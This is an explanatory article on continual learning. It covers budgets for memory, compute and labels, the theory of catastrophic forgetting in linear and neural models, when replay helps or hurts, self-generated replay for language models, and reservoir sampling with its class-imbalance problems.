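# Continual learning with online data acquisition: deciding which new data to keep as a stream arrives

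## Data streams, budgets and the choices a learner has to make

Continual learning is machine learning in which a model keeps training as new data arrives, instead of training once on a finished collection. The data comes as a stream of examples ordered in time, and later examples may not resemble earlier ones. Photo-sharing sites, factories, power grids and robots all produce such streams. A model that trains only on the newest part of a stream tends to lose earlier abilities sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A stream also usually brings more data than its owner can store, label or train on, so the owner needs a selection policy, which is a rule for choosing the examples that get those resources.

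### Gradient descent and the shuffled dataset

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, which together go by the symbol $\theta$. From an input $x$, such as a photo, it computes an output $f(x;\theta)$, such as a probability for each kind of object the photo might show. Training needs a measure of error, the loss $\ell(f(x;\theta), y)$, which is small when the output agrees with the correct answer $y$ (the label) and large when it does not. The gradient $g$ of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way against its slope:

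$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Computing $g$ over a whole dataset for each step would be slow, so the training program averages it over a minibatch, often a few dozen or a few hundred examples, and takes many steps with different minibatches.

This shortcut works because a minibatch drawn at random from the whole dataset has, on average, the same gradient as the whole dataset. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed, or iid. Without shuffling, the shortcut fails. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, which it always outputs, and its loss is $(\theta - y)^2$. The answer $y$ is 0 for half of the examples and 10 for the other half. On shuffled data $\theta$ hovers around 5, the value with the lowest average loss. Now suppose all the zeros come first. With $\eta = 0.1$ each step closes a fifth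 of the gap to the current answer, so $\theta$ settles at 0, and after ten steps on the tens it reaches 8.9. The updates now depend only on the tens, so nothing stops the loss on the zeros from rising from about 0 to about 80.

*Hypnos* (2026), which describes a platform for continual learning on small devices, identifies two assumptions behind ordinary deep learning that real streams break. The first is that the data distribution stays fixed, and the second is that all the data is available at training time. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (Aljundi, Lin and colleagues, 2019) states the goal for a stream as lowering the loss on the current example at each step without raising it on any earlier one. Enforcing this exactly requires one constraint for every example that has arrived, so storage and computation grow without limit. Practical learners therefore approximate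 the goal with fixed resources and have to choose which data to keep.

### One photo, five decisions

Suppose that in 2013 someone uploads a photo to a sharing site, and the photo shows a phone being used as a camera. Most of the cameras in the data that the learner (the model and the program that trains it) has received so far are stand-alone.

When a photo arrives, the learner can train on it now or skip it. It might skip a photo that resembles many others or looks corrupt, or skip one because the queue is too long. Queues are a problem for platforms that must screen every upload for misinformation or hate speech, because new data piles up during long training runs, as Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) point out in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*.

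Training on the photo normally requires a label, and labels cost money. For *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) sorted 7.8 million photos from the site Flickr by upload date, from 2004 to 2014, into eleven buckets of about 700,000 each. They obtained 3,300 labelled photos for each of ten buckets, less than 0.5% of the photos in each. They selected which photos to label before any training began, using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP ranked the photos in each bucket against queries such as "camera", and only the top 0.1% for each query went to human checkers, with at least three checking each image. About a fifth of CLIP's picks were wrong.

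Under the strict online rule, the learner uses each example for one update and then loses it, unless it puts the example in a replay memory, a store of past examples that usually has room for some fixed number $K$. Adding the phone photo to this memory is called admission. If the memory is full, the learner must also choose an older example to remove, which is called eviction. *CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal memory as the set of at most $K$ examples that would leave the lowest loss, over everything seen so far, after the *next* stretch of training. Nobody can compute this set because the next stretch of data has not arrived yet, so every admission or eviction rule has to guess from present evidence which examples will be useful.

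The last decision is when to replay, that is, to train on stored examples together with new ones. The method of Shanbhag and colleagues pairs each minibatch of new examples with an equally large one drawn at random from the memory, for instance ten new photos and ten old. In the toy model above, a batch of half zeros and half tens pulls $\theta$ back towards 5. Replay thus recovers some of the benefit of shuffling, but it requires extra computation for every replayed example. What to store and what to replay are separate choices, as Prabhu and colleagues stress, so a learner can make one well and the other badly.

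### Memory, compute and labels

Three budgets limit the learner's choices. The memory budget limits how much it can store, so it must discard examples when memory is full. The compute budget caps training steps per unit of arriving data, and the learner must divide those steps between new data and replay. The label budget limits how many arriving examples people can annotate.

Most research has treated memory as the scarce resource. Prabhu and colleagues think computation is scarcer for large web platforms, and the prices they give support this. At Google's cloud rates, storing the entire CLEAR dataset for a month costs no more than six cents, while a single training run on it, some 300,000 steps, costs about 100 dollars. They therefore let the learner keep everything and cap its training steps instead. In one of their streams, the learner starts with 1.2 million stored images and receives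 60,000 more at each of 20 time steps. At each time step it can take 400 training steps of 1,500 images, or 600,000 images in total. Like a memory limit, this cap restricts how much of the data the learner can use. At the fifth time step it can visit 40% of the 1.5 million stored images once, and at the twentieth only a quarter of the images stored by then.

On a small device, fetching stored examples from memory outside the chip uses orders of magnitude more energy than the arithmetic of training on them, according to the *Hypnos* paper. Elsewhere the case for a small memory looks weaker. *ProDER* (2025), a method for predicting faults in electricity grids, fixes the replay memory at 363 examples, which is 23.5% of the training set and takes up about 870 kilobytes. At that rate the complete training set would fit in under four megabytes. *ProDER* limits the memory because a store of everything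 grows with each new task, but at this size storage would become a problem only after a great many tasks.

In one industrial problem, replaying 10% of the old training cases gave about half the benefit of replaying all of them. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) describes a model that was trained to predict air flow around cars, adapted to a second family of designs, and tested again on designs from the first. Compared with adapting without replay, keeping 10% of the old cases cut errors on the old designs by 16% to 21%, keeping half cut them by 30% to 35%, and keeping all cut them by 36% to 42%. The choice of cases mattered much less than the number kept, since at the 10% level choosing for variety beat choosing at random by one or two percentage points.

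All three budgets can limit a learner at once. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) concerns a language model that turns requests into settings for a computing platform. Each label requires a search, so new training data comes a little at a time, and the platform has too little computing power and storage to train on everything again whenever some arrives. The memory holds up to $m$ examples from each earlier stage, or at most $m(k-1)$ at stage $k$, so it grows slowly as the stream continues, unlike a memory of fixed size $K$.

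### Predictive maintenance at Bosch

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to forecast when a machine will need repair, so that it can be repaired before it breaks down. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem with data from a high-volume precision-machining process at Bosch. Manufacturers often cannot keep historical data for retraining because there is too much of it, or because governance rules or the factory's own systems prevent it. The researchers' method addresses this by storing no old examples and rebuilding approximations of them from the trained model.

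The mechanism appears in the first version of the work, *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024), by Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel. It rests on a theoretical result about a broad class of networks: gradient descent drives the parameters towards a point where $\theta$ is roughly a weighted sum of the network's own gradients on its training examples. If that holds, one can run it backwards. When a new task arrives, the program fills a set of candidate inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ with random noise, gives them labels spread evenly over the classes, and then adjusts the candidates and their weights $\lambda_i$ to make this quantity small:

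$$\Big\|\, \theta - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta) \,\Big\|^2$$

Two further penalties keep the weights above a minimum and the inputs within a plausible range. The learner then trains on the rebuilt examples mixed with the new ones. This is replay with the network itself as the memory, so the learner doesn't have to choose which examples to store or discard.

In the 2026 study, the team tested the method on three public image datasets, a public industrial dataset, the maintenance data and streaming machine data from Bosch, and found large gains on all of them. The method saves storage but needs more compute. Before each new task, the 2024 version runs a separate optimisation to rebuild as many examples as all earlier tasks contained. The theory also excludes networks with bias terms or dropout, two very common components. The method raises a further problem for firms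 that delete records for governance reasons, because if a program can rebuild the training data from the model, deleting the records does not entirely remove the data.

### Three kinds of stream

Researchers mostly test selection policies on streams they build from ordinary datasets, and the way they build them affects how hard the problem is.

In a class-incremental stream, new classes arrive over time and the model must tell all of them apart. Experimenters create such a stream from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, by splitting it into five tasks of two classes each. After the last task, the model is tested on photos from all ten classes.

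A task-incremental stream also brings new classes, but the tester tells the model which task each test item belongs to. Shanbhag and colleagues split CIFAR-100's 100 classes into 20 tasks of five. The model only has to choose among five classes, so random guessing scores 20% instead of 1%. Their method reached 61.6% on this stream and 14.3% on a class-incremental version of the same dataset. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, including the number of tasks and the size of the memory, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much knowing the task helps.

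In a time-incremental stream, data arrives in the order of its real timestamps. One example is CLEAR, whose eleven classes stay the same from bucket to bucket while their contents change, so that "computer" covers a PowerBook in 2004 and a redesigned MacBook Pro some years later. Lin and colleagues object to the artificial streams because they change abruptly, so what a model learned on one task helps little with the next, and this may make the problem harder than it needs to be. In time-ordered data, however, nothing marks when the distribution has changed, so a learner that refreshes its memory "at the end of each task" can't tell when to do so.

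### Final average accuracy and the forgetting score

Write $a_{l,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$'s test items after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $l$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. Final average accuracy is the plain average over all tasks at the end of the stream:

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

The forgetting score takes each task except the last, finds the best accuracy the model ever had on it before the final task, subtracts the final accuracy, and averages these drops:

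$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \Big( \max_{l \in \{j,\dots,T-1\}} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j} \Big)$$

The accuracies below, in percent, are invented.

| Method | After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | task 1 | 88 | – | – |
| A | task 2 | 90 | 88 | – |
| A | task 3 | 70 | 75 | 89 |
| B | task 1 | 70 | – | – |
| B | task 2 | 69 | 68 | – |
| B | task 3 | 65 | 64 | 66 |

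Method A ends with an average of (70 + 75 + 89) / 3 = 78. Its best earlier result on task 1 was 90, reached after task 2, so it drops 20 points there. It drops 13 points on task 2, which gives a forgetting score of 16.5. Method B ends with an average of (65 + 64 + 66) / 3 = 65, with drops of 5 and 4 and a forgetting score of 4.5. Method A forgets far more but is still better on every task at the end. Method B forgets less partly because its best earlier results were lower, at 70 and 68. A model that gave the same useless answer throughout would have a forgetting score of zero.

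Janetzky and colleagues use a closely related measure, backward transfer, which compares the final accuracy on a task with the accuracy just after the model trained on it, rather than with the best accuracy. For method A, the changes are −18 and −13, which average −15.5. The sign is reversed, so negative numbers mean forgetting.

Accuracy and forgetting also rank methods differently in real results. Shanbhag and colleagues compared eight ways of filling the memory on a task-incremental stream from Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photos, with some classes much rarer than others. Their own method had the highest final accuracy, 42.9%, but also the highest forgetting score, 10.4 points. The method with the lowest forgetting score, 3.6 points, had the second-lowest accuracy, 35.1%.

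When the stream follows real time, final average accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model handles later data if the test items come from the same periods as the training data, as they usually do. A deployed model meets data from after its last update. Lin and colleagues found that testing on the same periods inflates scores on CLEAR. They propose testing each model on the next bucket instead, whose labelled photos can then be used for training.

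## Why training on new data erases what a model knew

Catastrophic forgetting can happen even in a model with two weights that trains on two correct examples, when one setting of the weights fits both.

### Forgetting with two weights

The model has two inputs and predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The loss is the squared error, and both weights start at 0. Example A has the input $x = (1, 0)$ and the correct answer $y = 1$. Example B has $x = (1, 1)$ and $y = 0$.

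Training on A changes only $w_1$, because A's second input is 0, and ends at $w = (1, 0)$. The model then predicts 1 on B, where the answer is 0. The gradient of B's loss is always a multiple of B's input, (1, 1), so training on B lowers both weights by the same amount until they add up to 0. That happens at $w = (0.5, -0.5)$, the closest setting to $(1, 0)$ that fits B. The prediction on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

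The weights $w = (1, -1)$ fit both examples. Training on B did not reach them because every pair of weights that adds up to 0 fits B equally well, and only A's loss depends on which of those pairs is chosen. Training on A again moves the weights to $(1, -0.5)$, and training on B again moves them to $(0.75, -0.75)$. Each further round halves the error on A, so repeatedly training on the old example along with the new one brings the weights to the pair that fits both.

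### Gradients that conflict

The same thing happens in any model that trains by gradient descent. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on a new example and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient on an old one. After a small step on the new example, the old loss is approximately

$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}) \approx \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

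The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. If the inner product is negative, the step raises the loss on the old example, an effect researchers call gradient interference. If it is positive, training on the new example also lowers the loss on the old one.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step on B takes the two-weight model from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.8, -0.2)$. At that point, the gradient is $(-0.4, 0)$ on A and $(1.2, 1.2)$ on B, and their inner product is −0.48. The formula predicts that the next step will raise A's loss by 0.048. The loss actually rises by 0.062, from 0.040 to 0.102, because the formula ignores the curvature of the loss. The formula also predicts no increase from the first step, because A's gradient was zero at $(1, 0)$, even though that step raised A's loss too.

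In a linear model like this one, training on one example doesn't change the prediction on another if no feature is nonzero in both inputs. If B's input had been $(0, 1)$, training on it would not have changed the prediction on A. Aljundi and colleagues aim never to raise the loss on an earlier example. For small steps, this amounts to keeping each of these inner products at zero or above.

### Learning as repeated projection

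In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022), Evron, Moroshko and colleagues analysed linear models with any number of weights and tasks. They assumed that training on each task runs until the model fits it perfectly, that no single task pins down all the weights, and that some setting $w^*$ fits every task. The settings that fit one task form a flat set, which for A and B is a line. Gradient descent moves the weights to the nearest point of that set, which is a projection in the geometric sense. Learning tasks in turn is therefore repeated projection:

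$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^*)$$

Here $P_t$ keeps only the part of the remaining error that doesn't affect predictions on task $t$. A projection never lengthens a vector, so each task either brings the weights closer to $w^*$ or leaves the distance unchanged. The model can still forget earlier tasks as it gets closer. In the example, training on B cuts the distance to $(1, -1)$ from 1 to 0.71 but makes the prediction on A worse.

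How much worse depends on the angle between the two lines. Call training on A and then on B one round, and suppose that the weights are at distance 1 from $w^*$ after the first training on A. After $n$ rounds the squared error on A is $(\cos^2\theta)^{2n-1}(1-\cos^2\theta)$, which gives these values:

| Angle between the solution lines | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
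| 10° | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| 45° | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.000001 |
| 80° | 0.029 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |

After one round, forgetting is worst when the tasks meet at 45°, as the lines for A and B do. After several rounds, it is worst when the tasks are nearly identical, because each projection between nearly parallel lines removes very little of the error. Evron and colleagues proved that a model trained once on each of two tasks forgets nothing, whatever the labels, if and only if every angle between the tasks is 0° or 90°.

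With many tasks, forgetting can be almost total. Suppose 90 more tasks follow the first, each turning the solution line by one more degree. Each projection multiplies the error's length by 0.99985, so at the end the error still has 98.6% of its original length. It is now perpendicular to the first line, so the squared error on the first task is 0.97. A learner that went straight from the first task to the last would have landed on $w^*$ and forgotten nothing. Evron and colleagues built a sequence in which most tasks lie close to the first, so the average loss over all tasks also approaches its maximum.

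Repeating the tasks removes this danger. If the learner goes through $T \geq 3$ tasks in a fixed cycle, forgetting after $k$ trainings is at most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$. If the tasks come in random order, the bound on expected forgetting is proportional to $1/k$ and doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

### Replay from the model's own samples

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the training text comes only from a new source, the usual loss in language-model training is lowest when the model gives the old source no weight, even if the model could represent both. Replay changes this only if old samples enter the training data.

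Those samples need not come from a store, because a language model can generate text that resembles its own training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 2-million-parameter model on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000 (keeping only the last three digits of the sum). With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. In a second run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and sampled problems from it. The samples looked just like the original problems, and training on them alongside the new task eliminated the forgetting.

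The replayed text enters the loss as a second term:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}}$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. One version of $L_{\text{replay}}$ trains the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the generated text, as in ordinary training. The other penalises changes in the model's predictions. At each position, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the frozen copy and the model in training give to each possible next token $i$. If the frozen copy gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the new model gives each 50%, the penalty is 0.37. If the predictions agree, it is zero. On text sampled from the frozen copy, the two versions have the same gradient on average, but next-token training is noisier because its target at each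 position is the one sampled token, not the frozen copy's full set of probabilities.

A larger test used a model with 205 million parameters, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then trained on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Ordinary training made the model better at mathematics but worse on the original text. With LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small add-on to the weights, the model learned less and forgot more. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether it used real pretraining text or the model's own samples, and next-token replay led to only slightly more.

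### Spare capacity and learning rate

Replay worked much less well in models that were already near capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would give a model with 6 million parameters room for 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They trained such a model on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter, and then trained it further on Spanish with the KL penalty. It could get better at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and $\lambda$ determined the tradeoff. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish with no loss in English.

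Saturated models are common because developers who want a model that is cheap to run train a small one for a long time, on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less with or without replay, although replay made more difference than size.

The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets. The team pretrained models on English and then trained them on Spanish, each to a fixed loss, varying the learning rate in each phase. A high rate in pretraining and a low rate afterwards reduced forgetting. Lowering the second rate brought diminishing returns, however, and halving it roughly doubled the number of steps needed. With replay, the team could use a high rate to reach the target loss quickly without the forgetting that a high rate otherwise causes.

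### Teaching Verilog to Llama

Most language models in use have been trained further to follow instructions, and such a model may not be able to invent realistic user requests to answer. Marek and colleagues avoided this problem by prompting Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, with only the marker that starts every text in its pretraining data. The model then produced text that resembled pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the start of a Python program.

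Researchers trained a Llama model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training taught the model Verilog but lowered these scores. Adding a KL penalty, which discourages changes to the model's predictions on chosen text, almost eliminated the drop. This worked both on the model's own samples and on pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3, used because Meta has not published Llama's. Replaying the OLMo data with ordinary next-token training made forgetting worse than no replay. A likely reason is that the model then had to learn this unfamiliar text as well, whereas the KL penalty only required its predictions on that text to stay the same.

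There is little evidence about long streams, because most of the experiments add a single new task. Most of the models have at most 46 million parameters, and only the Verilog test is at the billion-parameter scale.

### Perfect memory

In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD* (2020), Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe asked what any learner would need to never forget. The learner receives one task at a time, along with whatever information it has carried forward. A yes-or-no criterion determines whether a model still performs a task, for example that its error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every example. Each task therefore has a set of acceptable parameter settings. A learner is optimal if, after every task, its parameters lie in the overlap of all the sets so far.

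The two-weight model shows why keeping only the parameters is not enough. After training on A, the acceptable settings form the line $w_1 = 1$. A learner that keeps only the point $(1, 0)$ can't tell which changes are safe, and ends up at $(0.5, -0.5)$. It would find $(1, -1)$ if it kept the whole line, which it can do by storing example A. Perfect memory generalizes this idea. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one setting from every group of equally good settings that past tasks have not ruled out.

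The proof assumes that the learner must succeed on every sequence of tasks from a permitted collection, and that the collection is varied enough for some sequence to narrow the acceptable settings down to any given group. A future task could then require any of the remaining settings, so the learner must keep track of all of them. Real streams are more predictable than that, and a learner that tolerates a little forgetting needs to keep track of less.

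The paper's other theorem is that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the sets of acceptable settings can be any polytope (a many-sided solid with flat faces). This means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Linear models with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ produce such shapes, but they are not a convincing example of hardness, because a linear learner that has kept all its examples can find acceptable weights by linear programming, for which fast algorithms exist. The memory result seems more useful for judging practical methods.

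Knoblauch and colleagues use it to explain why replay had outperformed regularisation in earlier comparisons. Regularisation methods store no examples and penalise changes to weights that matter for old tasks, often judged by Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight. This amounts to a guess about the shape of the acceptable sets, usually a poor one. Replay keeps an approximation of the old data, from which the learner can work out the sets again. Samples from a frozen model can serve the same purpose, since perfect memory, as defined, allows the learner to reconstruct the past from either its parameters or stored data.

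### How much replay is enough

In practice, even a memory that is far from perfect greatly reduces forgetting. *Neural Succession* (2026) reports tests on 20 switches from an old task to a new one, with memories of 0 to 1,000 examples. Forgetting fell in every case as the memory grew. All 20 switches met the paper's 10% criterion for forgetting with 325 or fewer stored examples, and the median was 100. Each stored example helped most where the new task would otherwise have displaced the old one most, partly because there was more forgetting to undo.

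A small memory may protect some parts of a network better than others. According to *Head collapse, features stay*, networks often keep internal features that separate the old classes even after their outputs start to go wrong. A minimal memory was enough to preserve the features, but keeping the outputs correct required a much larger one.

Replaying abundant old data from a very large memory can reduce forgetting but weaken the learning of new tasks, as *Forget Forgetting* (2025) found on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, two collections of labelled photos. Marek and colleagues argue that a model with spare capacity can avoid this trade-off, but say it might lose its ability to learn on longer sequences.

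A network can forget earlier tasks even if it trains on all past data at every task. In *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026), Ding, Xu and Ji studied this in a two-layer network. Each input combines random noise with a signal, which points in a direction specific to the task and reveals the label. The network can get its training examples right by learning the signal or by memorising each example's noise, but only the signal helps on new examples.

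A later task $p$ adds signal for an earlier task $k$ in proportion to $\alpha_p^3 A_{p,k}$, where $\alpha_p$ is the strength of task $p$'s signal and $A_{p,k}$ is the overlap between the two tasks' signal directions. If the total signal for task $k$ is too small relative to the noise, a network that had classified the task almost perfectly ends up performing close to chance on it. If the total is large enough, the network keeps the task, and can even master one that it failed to learn at first. The proofs assume very few neurons and training examples compared with the size of the input, which makes noise easy to memorise.

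In a simulation with three weak and almost unrelated tasks, the network learned task 1 and then forgot it, even with full replay. Raising the overlap between tasks from 0.01 to 0.3 or 0.7 reduced the forgetting. In a separate simulation, putting the task with the strongest signal first helped the weaker ones when the overlap was 0.3 or more, but had little effect at 0.1. In the linear model, by contrast, tasks at right angles never interfere. In Ding and colleagues' model, an unrelated task adds noise for the network to memorise but no signal that supports the old task.

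These proofs assume that signals never point in opposing directions. *Understanding the Forgetting of (Replay-Based) Continual Learning via Feature Learning* (Wan et al., 2025) drops that assumption and finds that forgetting is harmless when the angle between two tasks' signals is below or slightly above 90° but harmful when it is much larger. Replay widens the range of harmless angles.

### When replay makes forgetting worse

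Replaying a few old examples can make a model forget more than replaying none, even when all the labels are correct and one set of weights fits every task. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* for the kind of linear model that Evron and colleagues studied.

Three examples are enough to show how replaying one old example can make a model forget another. The numbers here are simpler than those in the proof. A model has three weights, all 0. Earlier tasks contain example C, with input $(1, 0, 0)$ and answer 0, and example D, with input $(1, 1, 1)$ and answer 0, and the model fits both. The new example E has input $(0, 0, 1)$ and answer 1. Training on E alone gives $w = (0, 0, 1)$, which is still right on C but predicts 1 on D. If the model replays D along with E, the smallest change to the weights that fits both gives $w = (-0.5, -0.5,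 1)$. The model is then right on D, but its prediction on C changes from 0 to −0.5.

Replay removes the squared error of 1 on D but introduces one of 0.25 on C. Whether this reduces average forgetting depends on how often each example occurs. If C appears in ten earlier tasks and D in only one of them, average forgetting rises from 0.1 to 0.25. In the theorem, forgetting without replay shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows, while forgetting with replay stays constant. Replaying both C and D would have given $w = (0, -1, 1)$ and no forgetting.

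This construction stores the worst example, but a second theorem covers examples drawn at random. For a model with enough weights, there is a pair of tasks for which replaying $m$ random examples increases expected forgetting, even when $m$ is a fixed fraction of the number of weights. The two tasks are very similar, so forgetting without replay is small. The replayed examples narrow the range of weight settings that fit the second round of training and push the angle between the tasks towards the bad value of 45°. In a version with three weights and one replayed example, expected forgetting rises by at least 40%.

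Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also give conditions under which replay is safe. It can't hurt if the model would have forgotten nothing without it. With two tasks, if the smallest angle between them is at least 45°, replay also does no harm when averaged over random choices of the shared solution.

Replay can also increase forgetting in neural networks, though the effect is small. The researchers trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 6s and then 1s from 7s. Replaying two examples from the first task increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. When the first task was 0 against 1 and the second was 6 against 7, replay helped at every memory size. The researchers suspect that 0 and 6 look so alike that the boundary between them depends heavily on which examples the network replays.

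Replay can also backfire when tasks contradict each other, so that no setting fits both. Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning*, derived an exact formula for a linear model with $p$ weights and two tasks of $n$ random examples each. The learner stores $m$ examples of the first task and retrains from zero on these and the second task. Expected forgetting is

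$$F = \frac{n}{p}\Big(1 + \frac{m}{p-n-m-1}\Big)\|w_1^* - w_2^*\|^2 - \frac{m}{p}\|w_1^*\|^2$$

where $w_1^*$ and $w_2^*$ are the ideal weights for the two tasks. The last term is the benefit of replay, and the $m$ inside the brackets is its cost, which grows with the disagreement between the tasks. Take $n = 100$ and two tasks with exactly opposite ideal weights of length 1. With 300 weights, storing 50 examples raises forgetting from 1.33 to 1.61. With 1,000 weights, the same memory lowers it from 0.40 to 0.37. A larger model forgets less to begin with and also gains less from each stored example.

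When tasks are dissimilar, the timing of replay may matter as much as the amount. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) compares the usual method, which mixes old examples into training on a new task, with one that finishes the new task and then revisits the old tasks one at a time. In linear models, revisiting old tasks afterward led to less forgetting and lower error on unseen data when the tasks were less similar. A hybrid of the two methods also outperformed mixing in deep networks on real data.

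## Storing a random sample: reservoir sampling and class balance

A simple way to fill a replay memory is to keep a random sample of everything that has arrived. If the stream were known to contain a million examples, the learner could pick 1,000 positions at random beforehand and store the examples that arrived there. The length is usually unknown, though, and the learner can't recover examples it has discarded. Reservoir sampling solves both problems by keeping the memory a random sample of the stream so far.

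### The algorithm and its proof

Vitter (1985), in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir*, studied the problem for records on magnetic tapes of unknown length. The simplest method there is Algorithm R, which Vitter credits to Alan Waterman. For a memory with $K$ slots, it works like this:

1. Put the first $K$ examples into the memory.
2. When example number $n$ arrives, with $n > K$, draw a whole number $j$ at random from 1 to $n$.
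3. If $j$ is at most $K$, overwrite slot $j$ with the new example. Otherwise discard the new example.

Here is one possible run with three slots and six photos.

| Photo arriving | Number drawn | Photos in slots 1, 2, 3 | Chance that a given photo seen so far is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, –, – | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1, 2, – | 1 |
| 3 | none | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, from 1 to 4 | 1, 4, 3 | 3/4 |
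| 5 | 4, from 1 to 5 | 1, 4, 3 | 3/5 |
| 6 | 1, from 1 to 6 | 6, 4, 3 | 1/2 |

The claim is that after $n$ arrivals, each of the $n$ examples is in the memory with probability $K/n$. The proof is by induction. The claim holds at $n = K$, because the memory then contains everything. Suppose it holds after $n$ arrivals and example $n+1$ comes in. The new example gets a slot with probability $K/(n+1)$, as required. An older stored example loses its slot only if the draw hits that exact slot, which happens with probability $1/(n+1)$. The probability that the older example is still in the memory is therefore

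$$\frac{K}{n}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n+1}\Big) = \frac{K}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{K}{n+1}$$

In a random sample, every possible set of examples must be equally likely, which is a stronger condition than each example having the same chance of being kept. For example, a rule that tossed a coin and kept either photos 1 to 3 or photos 4 to 6 would give each photo a chance of 1/2, but it could produce only two of the 20 possible sets of three photos. Under Algorithm R, all 20 sets are equally likely, and the proof is again by induction. The memory can end up as a given set without the newest example only if it already was that set and the new example was not stored, and the chance of not storing it is $(n+1-K)/(n+1)$. A set that includes the newest example can come from $n+1-K$ different earlier memories, each with probability $1/(n+1)$ of turning into it, so the total factor is again $(n+1-K)/(n+1)$.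 Therefore, if all sets were equally likely before the arrival, they are equally likely after it.

The learner writes to the memory less and less often as the stream goes on. Once a memory of $K$ examples is full, it admits about $K \ln(N/K)$ more on average by arrival $N$. In a stream of a million examples, a memory of 1,000 admits about 6,900 more after the first 1,000. Vitter proved that no method that reads the stream once can admit fewer on average, and sped up Algorithm R by randomly drawing how many records to skip before the next admission, instead of drawing a random number for each record. Vitter's timing formulas for a VAX computer of the time give 160 seconds for Algorithm R on such a stream and about 5 seconds for the fastest version. A learner that trains on every arrival anyway gains little from skipping.

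Algorithm R needs only a counter, not labels, task boundaries or the stream's length. The CapyMOA software library's tutorial *Online Continual Learning* implements it in a few lines of Python. In the tutorial, a small network with a reservoir of 200 examples had 83% accuracy at the end of a five-task stream of handwritten digits.

### Rare classes drop out

A random sample has roughly the same class proportions as the stream, so rare classes are rare in the memory too. Suppose that the memory has $K = 100$ slots and a class makes up 0.5% of a long stream. The memory then holds 0.5 examples of that class on average. Each slot holds an example of some other class with probability 0.995, so the chance that the memory has no example of the rare class is $0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$. The chance of exactly one example is about 30%, and the chance of two or more is about 9%. With twenty such classes,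 an average of about twelve would be missing from the memory. The learner would need about 600 slots for a 95% chance of storing at least one example of a given class this rare.

A small random sample can miss whole classes even when all classes are the same size. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula $(1 - 1/C)^K$ for $C$ equal classes and $K$ memory slots, which is 35% for ten classes and ten slots. The paper describes this as the chance that at least one class is missing, but it is the chance that a particular class is missing. The chance that at least one of the ten is missing is 99.96%.

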